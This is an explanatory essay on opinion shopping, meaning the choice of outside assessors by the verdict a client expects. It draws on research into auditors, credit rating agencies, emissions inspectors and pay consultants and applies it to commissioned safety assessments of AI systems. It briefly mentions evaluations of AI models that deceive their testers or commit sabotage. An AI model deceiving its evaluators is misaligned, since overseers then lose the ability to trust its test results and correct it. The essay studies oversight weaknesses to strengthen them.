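# Opinion shopping in commissioned safety assessments of AI systems

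## What is opinion shopping, and why might it matter for AI safety?

Opinion shopping is the practice of choosing, keeping or replacing an outside assessor because of the verdict the client expects it to give. The term comes from financial auditing. Public companies must have an independent accounting firm check their accounts, but they choose and pay the firm, so managers who dislike one firm's reading of the rules can look for a firm with a more convenient one. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now similarly hire or invite outside bodies to test their models, review their safety practices and vouch for their compliance with the law, and the company usually chooses the assessor. Anthropic (2026), a leading AI developer, has warned of "evaluator shopping".

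The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, uses "opinion shopping" to mean a company's search for an auditor who will support an accounting method that suits its reporting goals, even though the method might make its accounts less reliable. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, quotes that definition and dates regulators' concern about the practice to the 1960s.

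*Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988), a note in an American law review, gives an example. A manufacturer wants to spend heavily for several years on a new technology without showing the cost in its own accounts. It sets up a subsidiary, sells the subsidiary's shares to outside investors, lends it the research money in return for notes that convert into shares, and keeps a dominant position on its board. The manufacturer's auditors object that this is form over substance and insist on combining the two companies' accounts. The manufacturer then consults a second accounting firm, which says it would accept separate accounts. When the first firm still warns that it will qualify its opinion, which means publicly withholding its full endorsement, the manufacturer replaces it with the second.

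In this case, two firms interpreted the same rules differently, and the company chose between them after learning each firm's interpretation, without anyone taking a bribe.

The SEC's wording works only if someone can tell a reliable account from an unreliable one. People often disagree about which accounts of AI risk are reliable, so it makes more sense to define opinion shopping by the client's motive. A verdict that a developer shopped for may still be correct, but outsiders have less reason to believe it.

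### The developer, the assessor and the relying party

The assessor can be any outside body that gives a verdict on a developer or its system, such as a testing organisation, auditor, certifier or law firm. A relying party is anyone who acts on that verdict without having chosen the assessor, such as a regulator deciding whether to step in, a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, or a member of the public who assumes someone has checked it.

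An assessment counts as commissioned whenever the developer selects the assessor, even if the assessor is unpaid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes an auditing profession for the most capable AI systems, points out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access to models and sometimes for funding. An unpaid research group that hopes to study the next model before its release could therefore lose that access if it displeases the developer.

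The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that an auditor's loyalty must ultimately lie with the people who invest in the company or lend it money, and with investors in general. Yet the audited company hires and pays the auditor, which Rietberg finds ironic.

People who rely on a safety assessment can rarely redo it themselves. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes assessors who see a developer's confidential material and publish only their conclusion. This protects trade secrets, but readers must then judge the conclusion largely by who reached it. If the developer picked that assessor for being easy to satisfy, a dangerous model could go on sale with an independent endorsement, and customers or officials might be less wary of it. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, warns that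 a poorly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

### Why a developer pays for an outside verdict

People discount what a company says about its own product. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading AI developers' industry body, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add independent methods and extra expertise. OpenAI likewise treats them as additional evidence for developers' claims about capabilities and safeguards.

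Legal and political pressure adds to this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing brings a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. In the United States, leading developers have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

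Brundage and colleagues add several commercial reasons. An audit can persuade governments and large businesses that hesitate to buy AI, and help a supplier stand out in a competitive tender. If a system later causes harm, the audit report is evidence that the company took recognised precautions. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether because they know too little to price it. An audit gives them data, so they can offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

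Developers commission safety assessments partly to find faults. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. A developer that wants to find faults has reason to hire the harshest tester it can. But the benefits in sales, insurance and court come from the verdict, mostly when it is good. A customer whose purchasing rules require "an independent audit" will accept a mild auditor's report as readily as a severe auditor's, unless the customer can tell the two apart. A developer may well want both a severe tester working in private and a mild one writing for publication.

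Companies have the same incentive in auditing. Rietberg notes that anything short of a clean opinion tends to lower a company's share price and can damage its credit rating. Managers often own shares, so they lose money too. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is probably a delayed release while its competitors keep selling.

### Five routes to a favourable verdict

A developer can get the verdict it wants in at least five ways, only one of which involves dismissing an assessor. The examples here are hypothetical.

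- Sounding out several assessors before hiring one. A developer asks three testing firms how they would interpret a borderline result on help with biological weapons, and hires the firm that would call it acceptable.
- Dismissing a strict assessor. An evaluator reports that a model deceived its testers, and the developer gives early access to the next model to somebody else.
- Keeping a lenient assessor. A developer renews the same auditor's contract every year because that auditor takes a generous view of the word "adequate" in the company's safety policy.
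- Narrowing the scope, which is the agreed list of questions, systems and evidence that the assessor may examine. A developer asks for a test of its public chatbot and leaves out the stronger model that its own engineers use.
- Publishing only the good results, also known as selective disclosure. A developer pays four teams to attack its safeguards and reports on the two that failed to get through.

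Opinion shopping is easiest to notice when a company dismisses its auditor. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) also counts keeping an amenable auditor as opinion shopping. A company can even change who judges it without changing audit firms. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* examines clients whose audits passed from one partner to another. An AI developer could do the same by asking an evaluation group for a different lead reviewer.

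Scope matters especially in AI assessments because little of it is fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its commitments while critical risks go unexamined. Depth matters as much as breadth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and cannot detect deliberate concealment or a gap between written policy and practice. An auditor at the next level could detect cherry-picked test results. A developer that chooses the level therefore largely determines what the auditor can find.

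*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) observes that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading. Each published result may be accurate, but readers can draw the wrong conclusion because they don't know about the unpublished ones.

None of the five routes requires bribery. A bribe pays an assessor to depart from its own judgement, but a client can shop successfully among assessors who all give their honest opinions. Shopping is also distinct from catering, in which the assessor softens its own standards to win or keep clients, though shopping by clients encourages it. Rietberg suggests that an auditor may feel pressed to approve a client's accounts just because other firms would, even if the client makes no threat, and thinks the documented cases of switching may be a small share of the total.

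Many changes of assessor are innocent. Rietberg separates opinion shopping from "auditor shopping", the ordinary search for a more competent or cheaper firm, and considers a lower bid the most common reason for switching. AI developers also have ordinary reasons to switch, though a developer that was opinion shopping would give the same ones. Evaluators specialise, so a company worried about deceptive models might go to Apollo Research and one worried about biological risks to SecureBio. Prices also differ a good deal. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more, with very high uncertainty. A developer might also have fair reason to drop an assessor who can't keep unreleased models secure.

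### What a developer can commission

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) says that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. Shlegeris usefully distinguishes work that generates new facts about a system from work that judges evidence somebody else has gathered. For opinion shopping, the firmness of the assessor's standard matters most, because a vague standard lets an honest assessor be lenient.

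A capability test measures what a model can do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a set capability threshold needs a second assessment of whether its safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Assessors often do this by red-teaming, which means attacking the system as a determined misuser would. Even numerical results can be less reliable than they look. Brundage and colleagues list several weaknesses: test questions leak into training data, some tests do not measure what their makers say they measure, and the success of red-teaming depends on the attackers' skill. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that examined a blueprint for federal AI rules, concluded that the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on unstated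 prerequisites. Most of the necessary measurement methods and thresholds do not exist yet.

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose, and a reviewer judges the evidence and decides whether the argument is sound. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In its proposals for regulation, Anthropic says that a reviewer should address whether the report gives enough information, whether its analysis is rigorous, whether the redactions are justified, and whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim. These are sensible questions, but they have no pass mark, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions about whether the same report shows that the risk is low, much as the two accounting firms did about the manufacturer's subsidiary.

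In a compliance audit, the assessor compares the developer's conduct with a written rule, either a law or the company's own safety policy. When the rule is specific, the findings can be quite firm. For example, an auditor can establish whether the required people approved a release before it happened. Company policies are often less precise. Brundage and colleagues find that companies tend to set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work, which leaves an auditor with little to verify. It is also odd to audit a company against a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that includes a section on selecting external reviewers, went through five versions between February and July 2026.

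Certification is a formal statement that an organisation meets a published standard. The best-established examples are in information security, where many companies obtain ISO 27001 certificates or SOC 2 reports (accountants' reports on a company's controls). These standards are mature, and a developer would find it harder to shop for a favourable assessor. But they cover ordinary corporate security, and outside checks on risks specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), are much less developed.

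A developer can also ask a law firm for a written opinion that some practice is lawful. The firm judges the practice against the law, which is clearest where courts have applied it many times. The law on AI is mostly unsettled, even on how much care a company must take when deploying an advanced model.

### Why the evidence has to come from older fields

Brundage and colleagues warn that audit standards that become too flexible will "invite opinion shopping by auditees". It is hard to tell from AI alone whether developers do this, how far their choices could distort the verdicts that other people rely on, and which rules would prevent it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing still depends on companies volunteering to work with outside evaluators. Companies and evaluators negotiate their contracts in private, and some published accounts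 of safety tests do not name the evaluator.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 public evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations, from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each of nine topics. The topic that includes how the evaluators were selected and paid scored lowest, averaging 0.15. Only 3 of the 20 reports gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people who took the tests for comparison with the AI, rather than the evaluators themselves. Readers of such reports therefore cannot tell whether a developer shopped for a favourable opinion or hired an evaluator in the ordinary way.

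Financial auditing has a far longer record. Public companies publish an audit opinion every year, and SEC rules make them disclose changes of auditor and related disagreements, so researchers can study the opinions companies received after switching. There is also a record of the sale of legal opinions on tax shelters, which is closer to the case of a developer seeking legal reassurance. Other industries have tried having someone other than the inspected company choose or pay the inspector. These comparisons are limited because auditors apply detailed accounting rules to thousands of companies, while perhaps a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of the most advanced AI, for a handful of developers and without agreed criteria. The older fields are therefore a better guide to how clients behave when they choose their own assessors than to how large the effect would be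 in AI.

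## How can the choice of assessor tilt the verdict, even if every assessor is honest?

Honest assessors make mistakes, and a developer that can choose among their verdicts can pick a mistaken one in its favor. Suppose each assessor has probability p of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and that the errors are independent, meaning that one assessor's mistake does not affect the chance of another's. The probability that all n assessors fail the system is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one passes it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one pass is about 23% with five assessors and about 64% with twenty.

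A relying party needs a slightly different number, the probability that a system with a pass is unsafe. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and every assessor passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If a regulator assigns the assessor in advance, 630 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones pass, so 8.7% of those that pass are unsafe.

If each developer can now try up to five assessors, stop at the first pass and publish only that, practically all the safe systems eventually pass, but so do 67% of the unsafe ones, or 202 systems. Of the 902 systems with a published pass, 22.4% are unsafe, compared with 30% of all systems before any assessment, so a reader now learns fairly little from a pass.

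The verdict tilts in this example even though no assessor has lowered its standards, and even if no developer knows that its system is unsafe. A developer that fails the first assessment may sincerely think the assessor got it wrong, and it would be right in 70 of 310 cases.

Publishing every attempt restores the information. The table sorts the same 902 systems by the attempt that produced the pass.

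| Attempt that produced the pass | Systems | Unsafe systems | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 690 | 60 | 8.7% |
| Second | 111 | 48 | 43.2% |
| Third | 45 | 38 | 85.9% |
| Fourth | 31 | 31 | 98.0% |
| Fifth | 25 | 25 | 99.7% |
| All | 902 | 202 | 22.4% |

A reader who sees only the pass has to treat all 902 systems alike. If the failures are also disclosed, the reader can trust a first-time pass as much as one from a fixed assessor, and should worry more about a system that passed on its second attempt than about an untested one.

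Assuming that errors are independent usually overstates the effect of shopping, because assessors may use the same tests, read the same developer documents and share the same blind spots. If the five assessors would all reach the same verdict on half of all systems and err independently on the other half, the share of unsafe systems among those with a published pass falls from 22.4% to 16.4%. If assessors always agreed, it would fall to 8.7%, because a developer would gain nothing by trying a second assessor. But the same overlap makes honest second opinions less useful, since a second assessor would miss whatever the first one missed.

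### Why complicated products leave more room to shop

Economists have developed the theory of opinion shopping mostly for credit ratings. A rating agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, with AAA as the top grade. The issuer, the company selling the bond, pays for the rating, and investors read it for free.

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias in ratings appeared only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that the growing complexity of the products could have caused it. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer can shop among the forecasts. Forecasts for a simple bond are close together, so the most favourable is barely higher than the average, but forecasts for a complicated product vary more, and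 the most favourable can be far too high.

If agencies' forecasts follow a bell curve around the true value, the higher of two independent forecasts exceeds the truth by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of five by 1.16. Doubling the disagreement between agencies therefore doubles both the bias in the published rating and the issuer's gain from shopping, even though no agency is biased.

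Raji, Xu and colleagues warned in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that the standards and scope of AI assessments may be unclear, so these assessments probably belong with those of complicated products.

### When the assessor wants the client back

So far the assessor has had no stake in the result. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds one. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency receives an imperfect private signal of which it is. The agency posts a fee and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the rating before deciding whether to pay to publish it, so an agency that proposes a bad rating may earn nothing. If an agency gives a high rating to an investment that later defaults, its reputation suffers and it loses future income. It therefore inflates a rating when the fee exceeds the future income it expects to lose.

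In the model, sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and discount its ratings, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that pension fund managers might be trusting because their pay barely depends on how the investments perform, or because regulations allow the fund to buy only highly rated products.

The model's main result is that two competing agencies often serve the market worse than one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but a second agency also gives the issuer another chance of a good rating, and the issuer can publish only the good one. The model also predicts more rating inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and inflated ratings are less likely to be exposed, and for clients that bring repeat business or large deals. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample of securities built from risky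 mortgages in which just 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. An AI evaluator has even fewer potential clients than the rating agencies did.

Shopping and catering need different remedies. In this model, paying the agency upfront, whatever rating it proposes, removes its reason to inflate the rating. The issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes, so the model also needs a rule that every rating must be published. That rule works only against explicit shopping, where there is an unfavourable rating to disclose. An issuer that can predict the agencies' views from their past ratings can go straight to the most generous one. There is then only one rating to publish, and it looks to the reader like a first-time pass.

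### Were rating agencies shopped, or did they cater?

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to separate the two explanations using collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into layers. Investors in the top layer, which normally carried a AAA rating, get paid first. The sample covered 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with AAA layers worth $1.8 trillion.

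CDOs rated AAA by only one of Moody's and S&P did better than those rated AAA by both. Their odds of an "event of default", a breach of conditions set out in the CDO's own prospectus, were a little over a third as high, after allowing for the type of asset, the year and the interest rate. Only about 11% of the deals had a single rating, so this comparison depends on a fairly small group. If the agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had merely shopped, the CDOs with two ratings should have been safer, since a missing rating might be a bad one that the issuer had hidden. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, because they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on CDOs with a single rating.

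Griffin and colleagues then obtained both agencies' detailed assumptions for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. Their models therefore implied different sizes for the AAA layer. But in the wider sample, when both agencies rated a layer and one called it AAA, the other nearly always agreed.

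The agencies narrowed the gap with adjustments made outside their models. When Moody's model allowed a AAA layer ten percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically approved about seven points more than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's added 3.5 points. Both agencies later downgraded the CDOs with the largest adjustments more than the others. Those CDOs should have held up well if the adjustments had reflected information that the models lacked. This is good evidence of catering, though not conclusive, because S&P also moved towards Moody's when Moody's was the stricter of the two, which could mean that S&P was using other information.

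This could happen without the agencies speaking to each other, because the investment bank arranging a deal could tell one what the other was thinking. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal while running the unit that rated such CDOs. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

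There is also evidence of ordinary shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that agencies were more likely to downgrade securities with only one rating, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse ratings from other agencies. Griffin and colleagues point out that this study examined the assets inside CDOs, not the CDOs themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Their own result seems the better guide to the CDO market. But catering depends on shopping, since an agency has little reason to relax its standards for a client that can't go to another agency.

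### Does more competition make assessors more lenient?

An agency under competitive pressure might soften its ratings even where shopping is nearly impossible. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress their ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this market to study the rise of a third agency, Fitch. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

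Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

Other researchers dispute this. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings when they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. In the market for government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. The evidence from ratings that issuers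 cannot suppress is therefore mixed.

Vehicle inspections allow a cleaner test, because there are millions of them and the driver usually wants the car to pass. New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out. A garage that fails a car may lose a customer who would have spent thousands of dollars on repairs and servicing. Passing a car that should fail is illegal, so leniency here is misconduct rather than honest disagreement.

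Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York facilities. Garages with more rivals nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The difference in pass rates was larger for cars whose results are easiest to manipulate, which suggests that the garages were changing their behaviour and not just testing cleaner cars. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient in response to competition.

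In New York, however, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found a tiny average effect in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*: less than 0.1 percentage points for each additional rival within 0.2 miles, in a state where 93% of cars passed anyway. They found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. Using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, they compared pass rates at existing stations before and after a competitor arrived. The overall pass rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose by about five points from a base of 90%, so the stations failed only about half as many polluting cars as before. Nearby monitors recorded roughly 20% more air pollution.

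Most of the damage came when a monopoly station got its first competitor, and further entrants added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where garages already had many rivals. Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened, apparently because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice. If AI safety testing works similarly, the arrival of a second credible assessor for some risk could matter much more than that of a tenth.

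### A case closer to expert judgement

Unlike an emissions test, advice on executive pay has no legal limit or measured result, which makes it more like a review of an AI developer's risk report. British companies hire consultants to advise on what to pay their executives, and a consultant who recommends more will probably please those executives.

*Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* (Goh and Gupta, 2010) studied companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms listed in London, from 2002 to 2008. Executives at firms that switched their main consultant got larger salary rises in the year of the switch, in absolute terms and relative to executives at similar companies. Their pay also became less risky, with a larger share in bonuses and a smaller share in company stock. Executives at firms that hired additional consultants got no comparable increase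 in pay.

The contrast between switching consultants and adding one fits opinion shopping, since a firm that only wanted more advice could have kept its old consultant. But a board that had already decided to pay more might change consultants at the same time, for instance as part of a wider change of strategy. Researchers who study companies that change auditors face the same difficulty.

### What pushes the other way

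An assessor known for leniency has less to sell, because its approval stops persuading anybody. Becker and Milbourn argue that this concern for reputation restrains assessors when they expect good future profits and their mistakes come to light quickly. Competition can weaken the restraint by reducing the future profits that a good reputation would protect. Slow feedback also weakens it, and many corporate bonds get their first rating ten or even 20 years before they mature. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations. Other researchers have found that competition improves the analysts' work.

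Concern for reputation would probably discourage an AI evaluator from wrongly claiming that a chatbot never gives out a certain kind of dangerous instruction, because users could disprove the claim within days. It would be a much weaker check on a judgement that the risk of a catastrophe is low, because that judgement can be badly wrong for years without anything happening.

The threat of lawsuits or penalties discourages catering but does little about selection. In the example at the start of this section, the assessor that passed an unsafe system had worked honestly and perhaps carefully, so a court might not find it at fault. Penalties have limits even against deliberate leniency. Chile's inspectors face intensive enforcement and risk losing their right to operate, yet pass rates still rose when competitors arrived. Barahona and colleagues note that when every station is lenient, no station's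 pass rate looks suspicious.

Liability can work better when it falls on the client, because a client that must pay for harm has a reason to want the truth. The Chilean results loosely fit this idea. Pass rates rose for both safety and emissions checks, but accidents did not measurably increase. One possible reason is that drivers still learned about their faulty brakes and repaired them or drove more carefully, whereas other people breathe most of the pollution. A developer would bear part of the cost of an AI accident through lawsuits and lost customers, but the damage from a very large accident could exceed everything the company owns.

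Readers can also protect themselves by assuming that developers shop for assessors. If readers knew that developers tried five assessors and published one pass, they would put the risk in the example at 22.4% instead of 8.7%, and would not be misled. But they would also assign the higher risk to a developer that had used only one assessor, unless it could prove that it had hidden nothing. Readers can also be suspicious of the wrong thing, as CDO investors were when they demanded higher interest on the deals that turned out to be safer.

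Even a disaster may not make readers sceptical for long. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,469 layers of European asset-backed securities (products similar to CDOs) issued between 1998 and 2018. After the financial crisis, the European Union began to require at least two published ratings for such products. Before the reforms, investors demanded extra interest when the agencies agreed, apparently because they suspected catering. They stopped doing so afterwards, but prices still showed signs of shopping, particularly for securities with fewer ratings, and buyers of AAA securities still relied heavily on the rating.

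## Do companies succeed in shopping for audit opinions?

An audit opinion is an auditor's published judgement on whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances. Most opinions are clean. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) examined roughly 19,000 opinions on American companies from 1996 to 1998 and found only 24 in which the auditor qualified its opinion or declined to give one. Companies have more reason to fear a going-concern opinion, which warns of substantial doubt that the company can stay in business over the coming year. About 6% of the opinions in the sample carried that warning.

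Before warning that a company may fail, an auditor looks for signs of trouble, such as repeated losses, and asks whether the managers' plans would fix the problem. This takes judgement, and auditors can err in either direction. A false alarm hurts a company that would have survived, while a clean opinion on a company that soon goes bankrupt hurts investors and can get the auditor sued. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (2021) models an auditor that issues the warning once the risk of bankruptcy passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake would hurt the auditor, so two competent auditors could agree about a company's chances and still give it different opinions.

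Managers have good reason to avoid the warning. Huang and Yu's *Does the market know?* found that in the 30 days before a warning, shares in the companies receiving it did 9.98% worse than shares in similarly distressed companies, so investors partly anticipate the news. *Going concern opinion and cost of equity* reports that raising money from shareholders also becomes more expensive after a warning. A warning may also help cause the bankruptcy it predicts, for instance if lenders and suppliers pull out in response.

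### Why the early studies found little

Researchers first looked for shopping by checking whether companies got better opinions after they changed auditors. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chow and Rice found in 1982 that companies that switched after a qualified opinion were no less likely to get another one than companies that stayed. In 1994 Krishnan compared outgoing auditors' last opinions with new auditors' first ones and also found little improvement. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Smith, who examined 139 changes of auditor that followed unfavourable opinions and suspected shopping in only five. Either auditors resisted attempts to shop for opinions, or companies switched for other reasons.

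Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that these comparisons were misleading. Suppose that 100 companies change auditors during a recession. Their old auditors warned 30 of them last year and would have warned 45 this year, because the companies' finances have worsened. Their new auditors warn only 30. Switching has reduced the number of warnings by 15, but a before-and-after comparison shows no change. The early studies also left out companies that considered switching but stayed because a new auditor would probably have been stricter.

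Nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received from an auditor it didn't hire, so Lennox estimated it. Lennox first built a statistical model to predict which companies get an unfavourable opinion, using the previous year's opinion, financial health, and whether the company changed auditors. The other factors can have different weights when the auditor is new. Lennox then ran the model twice for every company, once as if it had kept its auditor and once as if it had switched, to get the probability of an unfavourable opinion from staying (P0) and from switching (P1). Finally, Lennox tested whether companies tended to make the choice with the lower probability, after allowing for other reasons to change auditors, such as rapid growth.

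In an invented example with 200 companies, new auditors pay less attention to the previous year's opinion, which helps companies that had a warning and hurts those that didn't.

| | Warned last year | Clean opinion last year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a warning if the company stays (P0) | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a warning if it switches (P1) | 40% | 20% |
| Safer choice | Switch | Stay |
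| Companies that switch | 30 | 10 |
| Companies that make the safer choice | 30 | 90 |

Companies that would benefit from switching auditors do so three times as often as the others, and researchers using this method take that as evidence of shopping. They also use the method to label individual companies. A company counts as a shopper if it made the safer choice, whether that was switching or staying, so the 120 shoppers here include 90 that never changed auditors.

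Lennox applied the method to British companies from 1988 to 1994. They would have received unfavourable opinions more often if each had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors, which suggests that they were shopping successfully. Britain did not require companies to tell the stock exchange when they changed auditors, so the stricter American disclosure rules might have explained why American researchers had found no successful shopping.

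But when Lennox applied the new method to American data, shopping appeared there too, and the estimates suggested that it motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because the companies waited until they could tell what their current auditor would conclude, or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

### Distressed companies in the United States

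Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The act made auditors answer to a committee of independent directors instead of to managers, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee audit firms. *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019) used Lennox's method to test whether distressed companies still shopped for opinions.

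According to the American Accounting Association, which published the study, the data covered about 3,560 companies over nine years, or 11,628 company-years (one company in one year counts as one). Every company had reported a loss or negative cash flow from operations. An estimated 57% shopped for opinions. Of these, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. During the study, 142 companies filed for bankruptcy. Among them, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

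Chung and colleagues inferred shopping from a model and never observed a manager doing it, so these percentages are only indirect evidence. Suppose that the companies in the invented example ignored audit opinions, and that 20 out of 100 switched in each column. The method would still label 100 of the 200 companies as shoppers, because they happened to make the safer choice. Only 16% of these "shoppers" would receive a warning, compared with 52% of the rest, mainly because 80 of the "shoppers" had a clean opinion last year and were probably already healthier.

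So the 57% figure does not mean that most managers of distressed companies sought a lenient auditor, and the gap between 16% and 28% may partly reflect differences between the companies. The companies' choices are stronger evidence of opinion shopping, because they followed the predicted opinions even after the researchers allowed for other reasons to switch.

The comparison of bankrupt companies is more useful, since in hindsight nearly all of them deserved a warning. But it covers only 142 companies. Also, if going-concern opinions cause some bankruptcies, they raise the share of bankrupt companies that had a warning. That would widen the gap between shoppers and non-shoppers, because non-shoppers received more warnings.

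The results for companies that changed auditors are the most persuasive. Chung and colleagues found the extra missed warnings mainly among shoppers that switched auditors. If the method had simply labelled healthier companies as shoppers, one would expect to see the extra missed warnings among shoppers that kept their auditors too. Shoppers that switched also misstated their accounts more often, while those that stayed were no more likely than non-shoppers to have to correct their accounts later.

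Chung and colleagues suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure, because it has spent money getting to know the client and recovers that money only if it keeps the client long enough. A client willing to bear the cost of switching may also be especially keen to get a favourable opinion. The shoppers that switched tended to choose firms outside the Big Four, which are the largest international audit firms and have more reputation and money to lose than smaller firms. Audit firms that took on many of these shoppers also did poorer audits for their other clients. The shoppers may therefore have been finding auditors whose standards were already low, rather than persuading good auditors to make exceptions.

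### Did Sarbanes-Oxley stop it?

The law seemed to reduce opinion shopping only temporarily. Chung and colleagues compared data from before and after the PCAOB's creation in 2003 and found that shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, then returned to its earlier level. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Clients' Audit Opinion Shopping Behavior* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2016), also found the fall, but it compared 2001 only with 2004 and 2005, too soon to show the return.

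Enron's collapse probably frightened auditors too. Desai and colleagues cite research in which the share of bankrupt companies that had received a going-concern opinion rose from 40% before the collapse to 70% afterwards. If auditors later relaxed, shopping would have become easier again, though this effect is hard to separate from that of the law.

Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found going-concern shopping in data from before the law but, in contrast, none between 2005 and 2011. The choice of companies may explain much of the conflict. Newton and colleagues studied companies that had a Big Four auditor the year before. These were larger, more profitable and less risky than average, and fewer than 1% received a going-concern opinion. Shopping is hard to detect statistically with so few cases, and companies in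 no danger of receiving a going-concern opinion have no reason to shop for a different one.

Desai and colleagues included clients of smaller audit firms and looked only at companies with a loss and more short-term debt than short-term assets. Their sample had 3,795 company-years from 2004 to 2015, about a third with a going-concern opinion. They found evidence that these companies shopped successfully for opinions, though it was weaker for companies that moved to Big Four auditors. This supports Chung and colleagues' finding for the companies most likely to need a warning.

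Desai and colleagues' tables also show that a finding of shopping can rest on very few facts. The researchers used their shopping measure to predict which companies would change auditors, then replaced it with a yes-or-no record of whether the company had received a going-concern opinion the year before. The predictions fitted the data equally well, and the statistical evidence was exactly as strong.

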